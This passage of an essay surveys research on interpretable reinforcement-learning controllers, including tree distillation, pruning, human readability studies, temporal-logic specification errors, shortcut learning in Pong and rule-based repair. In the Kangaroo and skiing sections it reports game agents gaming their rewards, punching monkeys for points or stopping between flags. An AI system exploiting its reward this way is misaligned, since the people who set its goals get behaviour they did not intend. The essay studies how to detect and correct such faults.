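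The sum runs over all states s. The weight d(s) is the share of time the network spends in s, with later visits counting for less. The advantage A(s) is how much return the rule list would gain by taking the network's action once in s and then going back to its own rules. A(s) is zero where the two controllers agree, so the whole difference in return comes from the states where they disagree. Each disagreement counts according to how often the network reaches that state and how much the network's action there would change the rule list's return.

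With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction in front is 100. Suppose the controllers disagree in 1% of states. If the network's action is better by 0.1 in each of those states, the rules lose 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the network's action is better by 50, they lose 50. Action agreement is 99% in both cases. A(s) can also be negative, and then the rules gain by disagreeing.

In Garrido-Merchán's results, the nine-rule list for cart pole chooses the network's action in about 90% of states, but its return is only about 210, against 490 for the network. In the eight-rule game, Garrido-Merchán stopped training some networks early, then used a program to edit the extracted rules, keeping only edits that raised the return. The edited rules disagreed with the network's preferred actions in about 31% of states, but their return was higher by about 0.57, in a game where the best possible return is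 0.81.

Someone who knows only the rate of disagreement has to assume the worst about the stakes. The loss is then at most

2 × (largest reward in one step) × (share of disagreements) / (1 − discount factor)².

For fully trained networks in the same game, the share was 5%, which gives a limit of about 990. The actual difference was 0.07 in the rules' favour. Using the true advantages instead of the worst case lowered the limit to the same 0.07. That calculation needs a complete model of the game, with all 16,944 reachable states. For a simulator like the cooling house, one would have to estimate the returns by running both controllers.

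### Cutting a large tree down

Distilled trees are often larger than the task requires because the fitting procedure doesn't penalise unnecessary tests. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks for ten tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. They tried three ways of pruning the trees, including limiting their depth and replacing a branch with a leaf once nearly all the training states that reach it call for the same action.

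The most successful method on most tasks prunes the tree according to how often the controller visits each node when it runs. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the shortened tree. If the return has fallen too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. This check is necessary because a rarely visited node can be crucial. For example, a cooling controller might use one of its branches only in heat waves, when mistakes do the most harm. After each cut, the method also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which shortens the tree without changing its behavior.

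Ringer and Tokic list selected steps for a version of lunar lander with adjustable engine power, in which the original network scored 262:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves keeps 87% of the return of the tree with 1,024, so the size of a freshly distilled tree is a poor guide to how many rules a task needs. On most tasks, the return stayed high at first as the tree shrank and then dropped sharply, which gave a fairly clear point at which to stop shrinking it.

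The 32-leaf tree may owe part of its score to luck, because it was the best in a long series and returns vary widely between episodes. The trees with 33 and 31 leaves scored 194 and 168. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this kind of luck by running each selected controller again on 100 new episodes. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves. They concede that people might find a larger tree with clear conditions easier to read than a smaller one, and they leave studies with readers to future work.

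### What hybrids leave unread

For a game like Seaquest, where every small controller failed, developers can keep the rules short by giving part of the work to a neural network. In BlendRL, the rules are used for reasoning about objects, such as finding a path, while a network works from the pixels and handles quick reactions, such as shooting at enemies. The rules may fit on a page, but someone who has read them still does not know what the network will do or how much weight it will have in a given state.

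The length of the rules alone is therefore misleading for a hybrid. Kohler and colleagues expect their method to work for hybrids too, and unfolding one would also mean writing out its network, which could take up most of the bytes. The total would measure the hybrid's size, but not how much the network matters. To measure that, one can remove the network's contribution in logged states and count how often the chosen action changes, then run the rules alone and record their return. If the network changes only 5% of the actions but the rules alone lose most of the return, the return depends heavily on those few actions, which the rules do not explain.

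## Testing whether people understand the rules

A computer can count the leaves of a decision tree, or the decisions in which a hybrid's network overrules its rules, but researchers have to run experiments with readers to learn whether people understand the rules. Few do. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 mentioned tests with people, or something similar, in the title or abstract, and 128 of those had carried out such a test, or 0.7% of the total.

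The true share is probably higher. The search terms included "user test" and "user evaluation" but not "user study", the term Silva and colleagues use for their experiment in their abstract. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 conference papers, one in five of which had tested with users, and a survey of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, 17 of which had not. They point out that even if their own figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7%.

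Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, and some used only two or three experts. Others only asked people whether they found a method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously bad explanation.

### Following a single decision

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire about controllers for cart pole. Each participant received a crisp tree, a rule list and a neural network, and worked out what each would do in five states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished faster with them. Both differences were far too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

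Silva and colleagues report ratings and times, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives the share of correct answers. The study therefore shows that people found the tree and the list quick and pleasant to use, but not that they followed them correctly, since someone who misreads a threshold can also be fast and satisfied.

Silva and colleagues also altered their trained network before using it in the questionnaire. It had no hidden layer, so it amounted to a set of weighted sums, but the arithmetic was tedious, and they replaced the weights with binary ones to spare the participants. This probably reduced the difference in speed, and participants who saw the original network afterwards said that they would have given up on it. The effect on the ratings is less clear, because one of the statements was "The decision-making process does not make sense", and a network with altered weights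 may choose senseless actions even if it is easy to follow.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a later study with more participants, distilled a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree and asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four states. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust", but it shows the answers only in charts, without stating an accuracy, and it tested no other model for comparison.

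The questions also do not match the printed tree. The tree tests feature 13 first, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Most of these values are in the thousands, while the paper's worked example for the same tree uses values such as 6.81 and 11.71. A reader therefore cannot work out the correct answers from the paper alone.

Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that participants understood the controller's behavior. The rules use 16 unnamed features, each a number that a neural network computes from the screen. A participant could correctly follow "feature 13 is above 0.81" to an action without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the features' lack of meaning as a limitation.

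### Foreseeing a day and finding a fault

A reader can follow one decision of the cooling controller with at most two comparisons, but that is not enough to predict how warm the bedroom will be at six o'clock. Finding a fault is a separate task, because nobody tells the reader which state to check. If power can be either cheap or expensive in each hour, one day has 2²⁴ possible price patterns, or about 17 million, even without counting differences in weather, and nobody can trace them all. The reader has to notice what the rules leave out, such as cold days, and then imagine a day on which the omission matters.

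*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides good evidence that people can become better at predicting a model's output without becoming better at judging when to rely on it. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions and differed only in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. However, they were no better at following the model when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was the cause.

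These models only made single predictions, but the finding matters for anyone who audits a controller. A tree could get a perfect score in an experiment like Silva's even if it made readers less likely to catch a dangerous action.

Few experiments test what people understand about behavior over time. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes one design in which participants read a summary of an agent's behavior, watch three clips of about 20 seconds each, and pick the clip that shows that agent. One of the three agents pursued its goal, one was short-sighted, and one acted at random. This is a sensible test of a summary, but an easy one, because telling a competent agent from a random one takes much less understanding than predicting a particular failure.

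### Does every permitted plan win?

The most thorough experiments on finding faults concern specifications, which state what a system may do. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, which adds words for time to AND, OR and NOT. In signal temporal logic, G[12,18](setpoint = 30) means the setpoint is 30°C at every moment from noon to 6 pm. F[0,12](indoor < 20) means the indoor temperature is below 20°C at some moment before noon. Programs can learn such formulas from examples of behavior, and their developers often call the formulas interpretable.

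Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable in some way. Three cited social science research in support, but none had tested the claim on people.

They then ran a test themselves. In their game, a blue team on a grid has to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who stand still. Each of 62 adults saw a starting map and a specification for the blue team's movements, and chose one of three answers:

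- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

For example, a specification might require the blue player to reach the flag and stay away from red, but leave out the requirement to go home. Many winning plans satisfy this specification, but it is invalid because it also allows a plan that doesn't win, in which the player picks up the flag and stays there.

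The participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses such logic to check systems. They practised with feedback, and Siu and colleagues paid them for each correct answer. Each participant then judged 30 of 60 cases. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text, or decision trees with the conditions at the nodes.

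On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The three formats did not differ significantly. If each made up about a third of the cases, there were about 620 answers per format, so a ten-point difference would probably have been detected. Participants preferred the English text, and some said that unfamiliar symbols had held them back. But replacing the symbols with words did not measurably improve their answers, so the main difficulty was probably the reasoning.

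The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, though errors rose slightly with both. Length could still matter for longer specifications, since the longest one tested had 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues note that all but the simplest mobile robots need more.

#### Leaning towards "valid"

Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if it rules out every way for the blue team to lose.

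For an auditor, this is the worst kind of error because it means approving faulty systems. It also makes an average score misleading. If nine out of ten systems are sound, an auditor who approves every system scores 90% without finding any faults.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, since they were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with better scores (rank correlation 0.28). Siu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that practice in breaking rules, as in auditing or quality assurance, might help more than practice in writing them.

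### Small words that people misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied where the misunderstandings come from, using linear temporal logic, a related language that counts steps instead of clock time. They had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, without the speaker or the audience noticing. Over two years they surveyed three classes of students and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

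| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| English into formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Greenman and colleagues sorted the errors into a catalogue. The examples here apply some of its entries to the cooling house:

- *A missing "always".* The formula "if power is dear, the air conditioner is off" covers only the first moment of the day. It needs an "always" in front to cover the rest. Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas.
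- *A weak "until".* "Precool until power is dear" requires power to become dear at some point. Many people, including about half of the 57 students, accepted days on which it never does.
- *An exclusive "until".* Some people thought that precooling had to stop once power was dear. The formula allows it to continue.
- *The wrong moment.* People understood a condition but applied it one step too early or too late.

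A correct answer can hide a misconception. Someone who writes "precool until power is expensive, and power will eventually be expensive" has written a correct formula, but the second half is redundant. The writer may not know that "until" already guarantees that power will eventually be expensive.

Checking one given sequence was easier than translating. Only 4 of the researchers' 116 answers to the checking questions showed a misconception. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these data and again found that people did worse when the right answer was "no".

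Familiar words can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe Vinter's earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a formula mentioned real-world things, the participants tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the formula. Names such as "pedestrian" and "cold" make rules pleasant to read but may lead readers to make the same mistake.

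### Twice the time for the same accuracy

Students often learn more when they work with the material instead of only reading it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with specifications for a similar game, in which a player must reach a goal within 30 steps and keep away from opponents. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

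One group only answered "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups first had to draw paths that the specification allowed, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
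| Draw paths, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

Every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant. These figures exclude eight people who, judging by their speed or their answers, seemed to have given up. The overall average of 65% is not directly comparable to the 45% in the earlier study, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, 65% means they knew it in only 30% of cases.

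The drawings help to explain why the extra work achieved so little. In the group without checking, 34% of the paths broke the specification, which shows that many participants had misunderstood what it allowed. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn correct paths. They had found three winning paths without finding a losing one. The rule that "valid" required three winning paths may have encouraged this mistake, because it led people to look for winning paths rather than a losing one.

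One participant found a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest teaching people to look for such cases, or having a program find plans that only just satisfy the specification and show them to the reader.

Siu is an author of both experiments, so they are not fully independent, but Greenman and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. The claim they challenge is still common. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logic "compact and interpretable" in its opening lines, then says that non-experts are prone to errors when writing it. In its method, a program works out the formula by questioning someone who knows the intended behavior, which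 the paper illustrates with a simulated teacher.

### From specifications to controllers

These results do not transfer directly to learned controllers. A specification allows many plans, and the participants had to judge all of them. The cooling rules return one setpoint for each state, so following them requires no search. They also contain no "until" or "eventually", and because the controller applies them again at every step, nobody has to remember an "always". The 45% therefore does not show that people misread a three-rule controller more than half the time.

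The trees also differed, with Siu's showing which plans the specification allowed and Silva's selecting an action. Siu and colleagues found no advantage for trees, while Silva and colleagues found one in speed and ratings. These results do not conflict, because the readers had different tasks.

The similarity returns when the question is about everything a controller might do. "The bedroom never gets warmer than 28°C" is a claim about every possible summer day, just as "valid" was a claim about every permitted plan. A reader who approves the controller after imagining one ordinary day when the house stays comfortable makes the same mistake as the participants who stopped once they found a winning plan. I expect the affirmation bias to carry over to such questions more readily than the misreadings of "until", because it comes from how people search rather than from the notation.

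Siu and colleagues are cautious about drawing practical conclusions. Their participants were new to the game, did not know how often specifications were faulty, and lost only a small payment when they were wrong. A building engineer knows how houses behave and may lose a customer over a mistake. That could make engineers more careful, but years of working with sound controllers could also make them quicker to approve the next one.

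### How to test the cooling rules

Suppose a company claims that building engineers can find faults in its cooling controllers by reading the rules. Testing this claim requires engineers who did not help design the controllers. Students are easier to recruit, but we would learn little about engineers from their results. Designers are poor judges of their own work, and Suh and colleagues cite a finding that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand methods they helped develop.

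The researchers could prepare 20 controllers and plant a fault in ten of them. One fault might be a price threshold so low that the air conditioner never runs. Another might swap the first two cooling rules, so that the controller sets 15°C in the middle of the expensive hours. The researchers should use a simulator to confirm that each fault does harm and that the other ten controllers have no serious faults. The engineers should not know how many controllers are faulty.

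The test should include separate tasks for following a decision, predicting a day and finding a fault, because success at one does not imply success at the others. The first two tasks should use states and days that did not appear in the instructions and that call for a variety of actions. Cart pole has only two actions, so guessing gives 50%. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks that Qian and colleagues trained took the same action in every recorded state, so anyone who noticed this could predict those actions perfectly without reading the rules.

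For the third task, an engineer who calls a controller faulty should name a state in which it goes wrong. This separates people who have found the fault from those who only suspect one. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing several specifications at once and asking which is valid, so that people cannot simply approve what they are shown. The same could work with controllers.

#### A fair comparison

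A good score does not show that the rules helped, since experienced engineers might find the faults without them. A second group should judge the same 20 controllers under the same time limit, using a week of recorded temperatures, prices and setpoints instead of the rules. If the company wants to claim that rules are better than another form, such as a weighted sum, both forms have to describe controllers that behave identically, as in the experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Otherwise people may be reacting to differences in behavior rather than form.

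Studies should report scores for sound and faulty controllers separately. Suppose the engineers review equal numbers of each, approving 90% of the sound controllers and rejecting 30% of the faulty ones. Their overall accuracy is 60%, which looks slightly better than guessing, but they miss 70% of the faulty controllers.

The engineers should also state how confident they are in each answer, before they learn whether it was right. If they are as sure of their mistakes as of their correct answers, nobody can use their confidence to decide which controllers need a second look. General ratings of clarity cannot replace the scores. Siu's participants preferred English text but did no better with it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), by contrast, a new kind of summary helped 20 participants answer questions about how a team of agents worked together,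 but they showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings, possibly because the older flowcharts looked more familiar.

#### How many people?

Small studies give imprecise results. If 15 people answer five questions each and 90% of the answers are right, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 75) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The true accuracy could then easily be anywhere between 83% and 97%.

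This assumes that the 75 answers are independent, which is unlikely, because someone who misunderstands the first question will probably misunderstand the next. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person and m is the number of answers per person, the quantity under the square root has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

| Correlation between one person's answers | Standard error |
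|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 6.0 points |
| 1 | 7.7 points |

In the last row, each person gets either everything right or everything wrong, so the study has only 15 useful answers.

Comparing two groups takes more people. A study needs about 200 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy at the usual significance level. If each person gives five answers, and those answers have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, that comes to nearly 120 people per group. A study needs fewer people if each person reads both forms, though they may learn from the first and do better on the second.

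The controllers and states in a study are samples, just as the participants are. The 50 participants who read the Ms. Pac-Man tree all answered the same four questions about it. Recruiting 500 would have given a more precise result for those four questions but no more information about other trees.

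## Using the rules to predict failures and correct the controller

The people who read the Ms. Pac-Man tree only had to name its next action. An engineer who reads a controller's rules usually wants to predict where the controller will fail and change it so that it doesn't. Researchers can test both by checking whether the predicted failures occur and whether the change removes them. The best-documented case comes from the video game Pong.

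### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and each wins a point when the other misses. A game's score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play from the screen. The networks averaged 16.4, slightly better than the human reference score of 14.6. Random play scores −20.7.

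Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps, which color each part of the screen by how much it affects a network's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looks sensible, since a good player tracks the ball and their own paddle and aims away from the opponent's. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the same networks did no better than random play, even though the paddle still returned the ball and the task had not changed.

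The cause was that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the two had a correlation of 99.6%. A network can therefore place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's, which may even be more reliable than looking at the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen. An importance map cannot distinguish a network that watches the opponent in order to aim from one that uses the opponent to locate the ball, since both depend on the same pixels. The researchers' project page, TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, summarizes the lesson as "Heatmaps are not enough".

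### From objects to relations to a tree

Delfosse and colleagues came across the problem while working on a different kind of controller, which they call SCoBots (short for "successive concept bottleneck agents"). It reaches a decision in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, and current and previous position.
2. A fixed set of functions written by people computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
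3. A decision tree chooses the action from the relations and properties.

Only the last stage learns from rewards. The researchers first train a small neural network to choose the actions, then use VIPER to distil it into a tree that replaces the network.

The relations shorten the tree, as the richer conditions did in Garrido-Merchán's grid game. The tree can check "my paddle is more than five pixels below the ball" with a single test if the vertical distance is available. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine games.

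The SCoBots tree averaged 17.2 at Pong, about as well as the networks that saw the screen. But when the researchers followed its path for one state of the game, they found that it chose the action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led them to examine how the opponent moves and discover the correlation. When they then hid the opponent, the scores of both the tree and the networks fell to the level of random play.

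### Reading the tree and altering the game

Without the tree, the researchers would have had little reason to hide the opponent's paddle rather than change the ball's speed or something else. They also needed the altered game, because the tree alone did not show that the controller would fail. Relying on the opponent's paddle works very well in ordinary Pong, and a reader who did not know how the game moves that paddle could have mistaken the tree's test for a clumsy way of aiming. Predicting the failure required knowing both the rule and how the game moves the paddle, and considering that this movement might change.

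The altered game is the only direct evidence about the networks that play from the screen. A tree distilled from a different controller can't show for certain what those networks learned, even if both learned the same trick. So the Pong case supports the claim that a readable controller can help people find a fault, but not that readers in general would find it. The people who found it had designed the system, and nobody has reported giving the tree to outsiders to see how many notice the fault.

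### Removing the paddle

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the controller by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. They also left out some inputs that don't matter in Pong, such as colors. The new controller averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and it could also play with the opponent hidden. They show the scores for the altered versions only in a chart, but the score with the hidden opponent should stay near 17.5, because a controller that receives no information about the opponent acts the same way whether or not the opponent is visible. The old tree's score fell to around −20.7 when the opponent was hidden.

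The researchers also tested a "lazy" opponent, which stops moving once it has returned the ball. This misleads a controller that steers by the opponent's paddle, because that paddle no longer shows where the ball is. The new controller cannot be misled this way, but its score may still change because a lazy opponent plays differently.

Deleting the distance between the paddles would probably not have been enough without also deleting the opponent's position, because the small network that learns first can compute a distance from two positions. Networks of this kind did about as well without any relations on eight of the nine games.

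The researchers read the rules to decide which inputs to remove, then trained a new controller without them instead of editing the old tree. Deleting the tests that mention the opponent from the old tree would have left the controller with hardly any way to follow the ball.

All this assumes that the first stage identifies and locates objects correctly. In these experiments, a program read the objects' positions from the game's memory almost without error. Delfosse and colleagues also tried a worse extractor, which missed 5% of the objects and shifted positions at random by a few pixels. Controllers trained with it did about as well as those trained with accurate positions on every game except Kangaroo, but they chose their actions with neural networks, so the test is weak evidence about trees. If the positions came from a camera, someone would also have to check that the object labeled "opponent"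 is the opponent before deleting it.

#### Faults in the reward

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the controllers learned to stay there and punch. The rules accurately describe the behavior that the reward encouraged, so the reward needs to change. Delfosse and colleagues added a bonus for moving towards the joey and trained a new controller, which completed the level.

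The effect of such a change can be hard to foresee. In a skiing game, the player should pass between pairs of flags, so the researchers first added a reward for being close to both flags. The controller learned to stop between them. When the researchers also added a reward for speed, the score rose from −23,004 to −6,530. Random play scores −17,098 and people score −4,336. The researchers describe the result as human scores, but it is only about 83% of the way from random play to human play.

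### Easier games that trained controllers lose

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to many games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, which they make by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs. For the lazy opponent in Pong, they freeze its paddle whenever the ball is moving towards the learner. They tested networks from six training methods on it without further training:

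| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing badly. The performance of IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, hardly changed, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. IMPALA was also far from the best player in the ordinary game, so choosing a controller by its return would have meant picking one that depends on the opponent's paddle.

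A fall in score is hard to interpret if the new game is more difficult. Blüml and colleagues therefore recruited about 130 people, let each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, and measured their scores on the original and on one variation. People did better on 13 variations, including the lazy opponent. They did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

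The SCoBots trees lost about 20% of their performance over all variations, the smallest loss of any controller tested. On 9 of the 15 games from the human study, they lost less than 30%. Color changes hardly affected them, because they receive a list of objects instead of pixels, but many changes to the gameplay still caused large losses. A controller with readable rules can thus be more robust than a network and still fail in games that people find easier.

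Blüml and colleagues conclude that the networks choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The Pong result supports this well because there is independent evidence of what the controllers rely on. In other games, a low score shows only that the controller depended on something the researchers changed. For example, a network trained only on moving cars may behave oddly when all the cars in a road-crossing game stand still, even if it wasn't relying on any particular shortcut before. In one variation of a bank robbery game, two police cars constantly chase the player. Every network tested scored 0, but this was also the game in which people did slightly worse, so it is a poor example of a simplification.

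Kangaroo is a more instructive example. In one variation, the monkeys and their coconuts no longer threaten the player, who can walk up to the joey unharmed. The PPO network's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Anyone who knew from the earlier work that controllers in this game rely on punching monkeys for points could have predicted a collapse before running the game.

### Rewriting a learned program

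The logic programs of Baugh and colleagues allow more direct correction, because an edited program can go back into the network without new training.

Baugh and colleagues tried this in the corridor with doors, where the agent has to turn right, open three doors and walk to the goal. The shortest solution takes eight steps, and each step gives a reward of −1, so the best return is −8. They then changed how the task ends. In one variant, the agent must stop in front of the goal and use the door-opening action, "toggle", on it. In the other, it must step onto the goal and then toggle. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor did not finish either variant within the 270-step limit. The edited programs finished both in the minimum number of steps, eight for the first and nine for the second.

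For the first variant, the edited program reads:

```
turn right   if a5 and a8
go forward   if a2 and not a1
toggle       if a3
toggle       if a1 and a12 and not a3
```

It is short, and its structure is easy to follow, but nobody could have written the last line without knowing what a1, a3 and a12 stand for. The network created these conditions during training. Baugh and colleagues' method can describe each one in terms of the squares the agent sees, and an editor has to work from those descriptions.

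The experiment shows that a person can steer a learned program by hand. It is weaker evidence that this is easy, because the editors had built the system and already knew the correct sequence of actions. The comparison with the ordinary network is also unfair, since a person added information about the new goal to the program but not to the network. A fairer comparison would give the network a short period of extra training on the new task and measure the time and effort that takes.

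How easily someone can edit a program depends heavily on its size. One program for blackjack has 37 rules that define conditions and 201 more that assign probabilities to the two actions. In the taxi task, a single condition can consist of more than a hundred excluded state numbers. Someone could change a line in either program but would have little idea what else the change affects.

### Testing rules by enforcing them

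Some controllers are neural networks that people want to keep. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a three-step method that uses rules to find and correct faults in such networks.

First, a program analyzes 600 episodes of the network's play and extracts rules that describe parts of its behavior. Each rule names an action that the network takes or avoids in certain situations. One rule from a Pac-Man game is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". The program keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.

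Next, the program extends each rule to similar situations, using relations that a person has written. Turning the Pac-Man board by 90 degrees should turn the correct action with it, so the rule about north also yields rules about east, south and west. Software testers call such a relation metamorphic, meaning that it specifies how the output should change when the input changes, but not what the correct output is. For the cooling house, one could require the same setpoint at different hours if the temperatures and prices are the same. A controller that goes by the clock instead of the price would violate this requirement.

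Finally, the network plays again while the program forces the actions that the extended rules require and blocks those they forbid. If the total reward rises significantly, the network had a weakness. It had learned something useful for one situation but had not applied it to the others.

The last step is needed because a controller can satisfy a relation of this kind and still be wrong. For example, a Pac-Man that walks into walls in all four directions passes a symmetry test. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned controllers, makes the same point: metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Tappler and colleagues call their method the first metamorphic testing for reinforcement learning, but *Gimitest* cites earlier uses from 2022 and 2023.

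LEGIBLE was tested on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five trained networks for each. For comparison, the experiments also enforced random rules of similar number and length. A network was corrected by combining the rule sets that had raised its reward, adding each one only if it raised the reward further. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Weaknesses found with extended rules | With random rules | Original reward | Reward with rules enforced | Reward after twice the training |
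|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 13% | 1% | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 16% | 0% | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Fast highway | 12% | 20% | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 24 | 29 | 26 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

The percentages are shares of the rule sets tested. On the Pac-Man levels, the extended rules clearly exposed more weaknesses than random ones did. One simple weakness was that the networks had not fully learned to avoid walking into walls. For some directions, they had learned the rule only with unnecessary extra conditions. Enforcing a handful of rule sets raised the average reward on every task, and always raised it more than twice as much training did, though the gain at the intersection was small.

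On three of the driving tasks, random rules found more weaknesses than the extended ones. On the ordinary highway, the figure was 14% for random rules and 5% for extended ones, which is about what a test at the usual significance level can produce by chance. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not fit these tasks well, or that the networks generalise well on them and have other faults.

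### Is control enough?

One objection to all these corrections is that a successful edit proves control over one behavior but not an understanding of the controller. The random rules strengthen this objection, because some of them raised the reward when enforced even though generating them required no understanding. Anyone who can try many edits and keep the best will eventually improve a poor controller. An improvement is evidence of understanding only if the editor had a reason to expect it before the test.

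Users can often manage with the ability to correct a controller, without fully understanding it, when the fault is known and somebody can test the correction. For example, an engineer whose cooling controller wastes money by precooling on cold days wants it to stop doing so, and doesn't need a complete theory of the controller. LEGIBLE works under these conditions, with a simulator that can run tens of thousands of episodes for each network.

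Successful repairs are a weaker argument when faults are still undiscovered. Removing the opponent from the inputs ended the controller's dependence on it in Pong, but trees of the same family still lost points in many other altered games. An auditor who has to approve a controller needs grounds for thinking that no serious fault remains, and a list of successful repairs doesn't provide them.

Even a small edit can require more understanding than it seems to. Suppose the engineer adds the rule "don't precool if it is below 20°C outside". On a day that starts at 18°C and reaches 33°C, the house is now not cooled before the expensive hours, and the bill or the bedroom temperature goes up. The edit works as the engineer intended on cold days but causes a new fault on hot days with cool mornings. A similar oversight produced the skiers who stopped between the flags.

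To test for more than local control, the engineer can write down, before running the edited controller, on which days its setpoints will differ from the old ones and whether the bill will rise or fall. A simulator then runs both versions through the year. Correctly predicting the differences on hot days with cool mornings shows that the engineer understands something about the controller and the house, beyond how to change the controller.

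Researchers could run the same test with more readers by using altered games. They could show one group a SCoBots tree and descriptions of the HackAtari variations, and ask in which variations the controller's score will fall. A second group could see importance maps or recordings of play instead of the tree. The comparison would need care because scores usually fall. The PPO networks of Blüml and colleagues scored lower in 26 of 32 variations, so a person who predicted a fall every time would have been right about them in 81% of cases without reading anything. Predictions that the score will not fall in a particular variation are therefore the informative ones.
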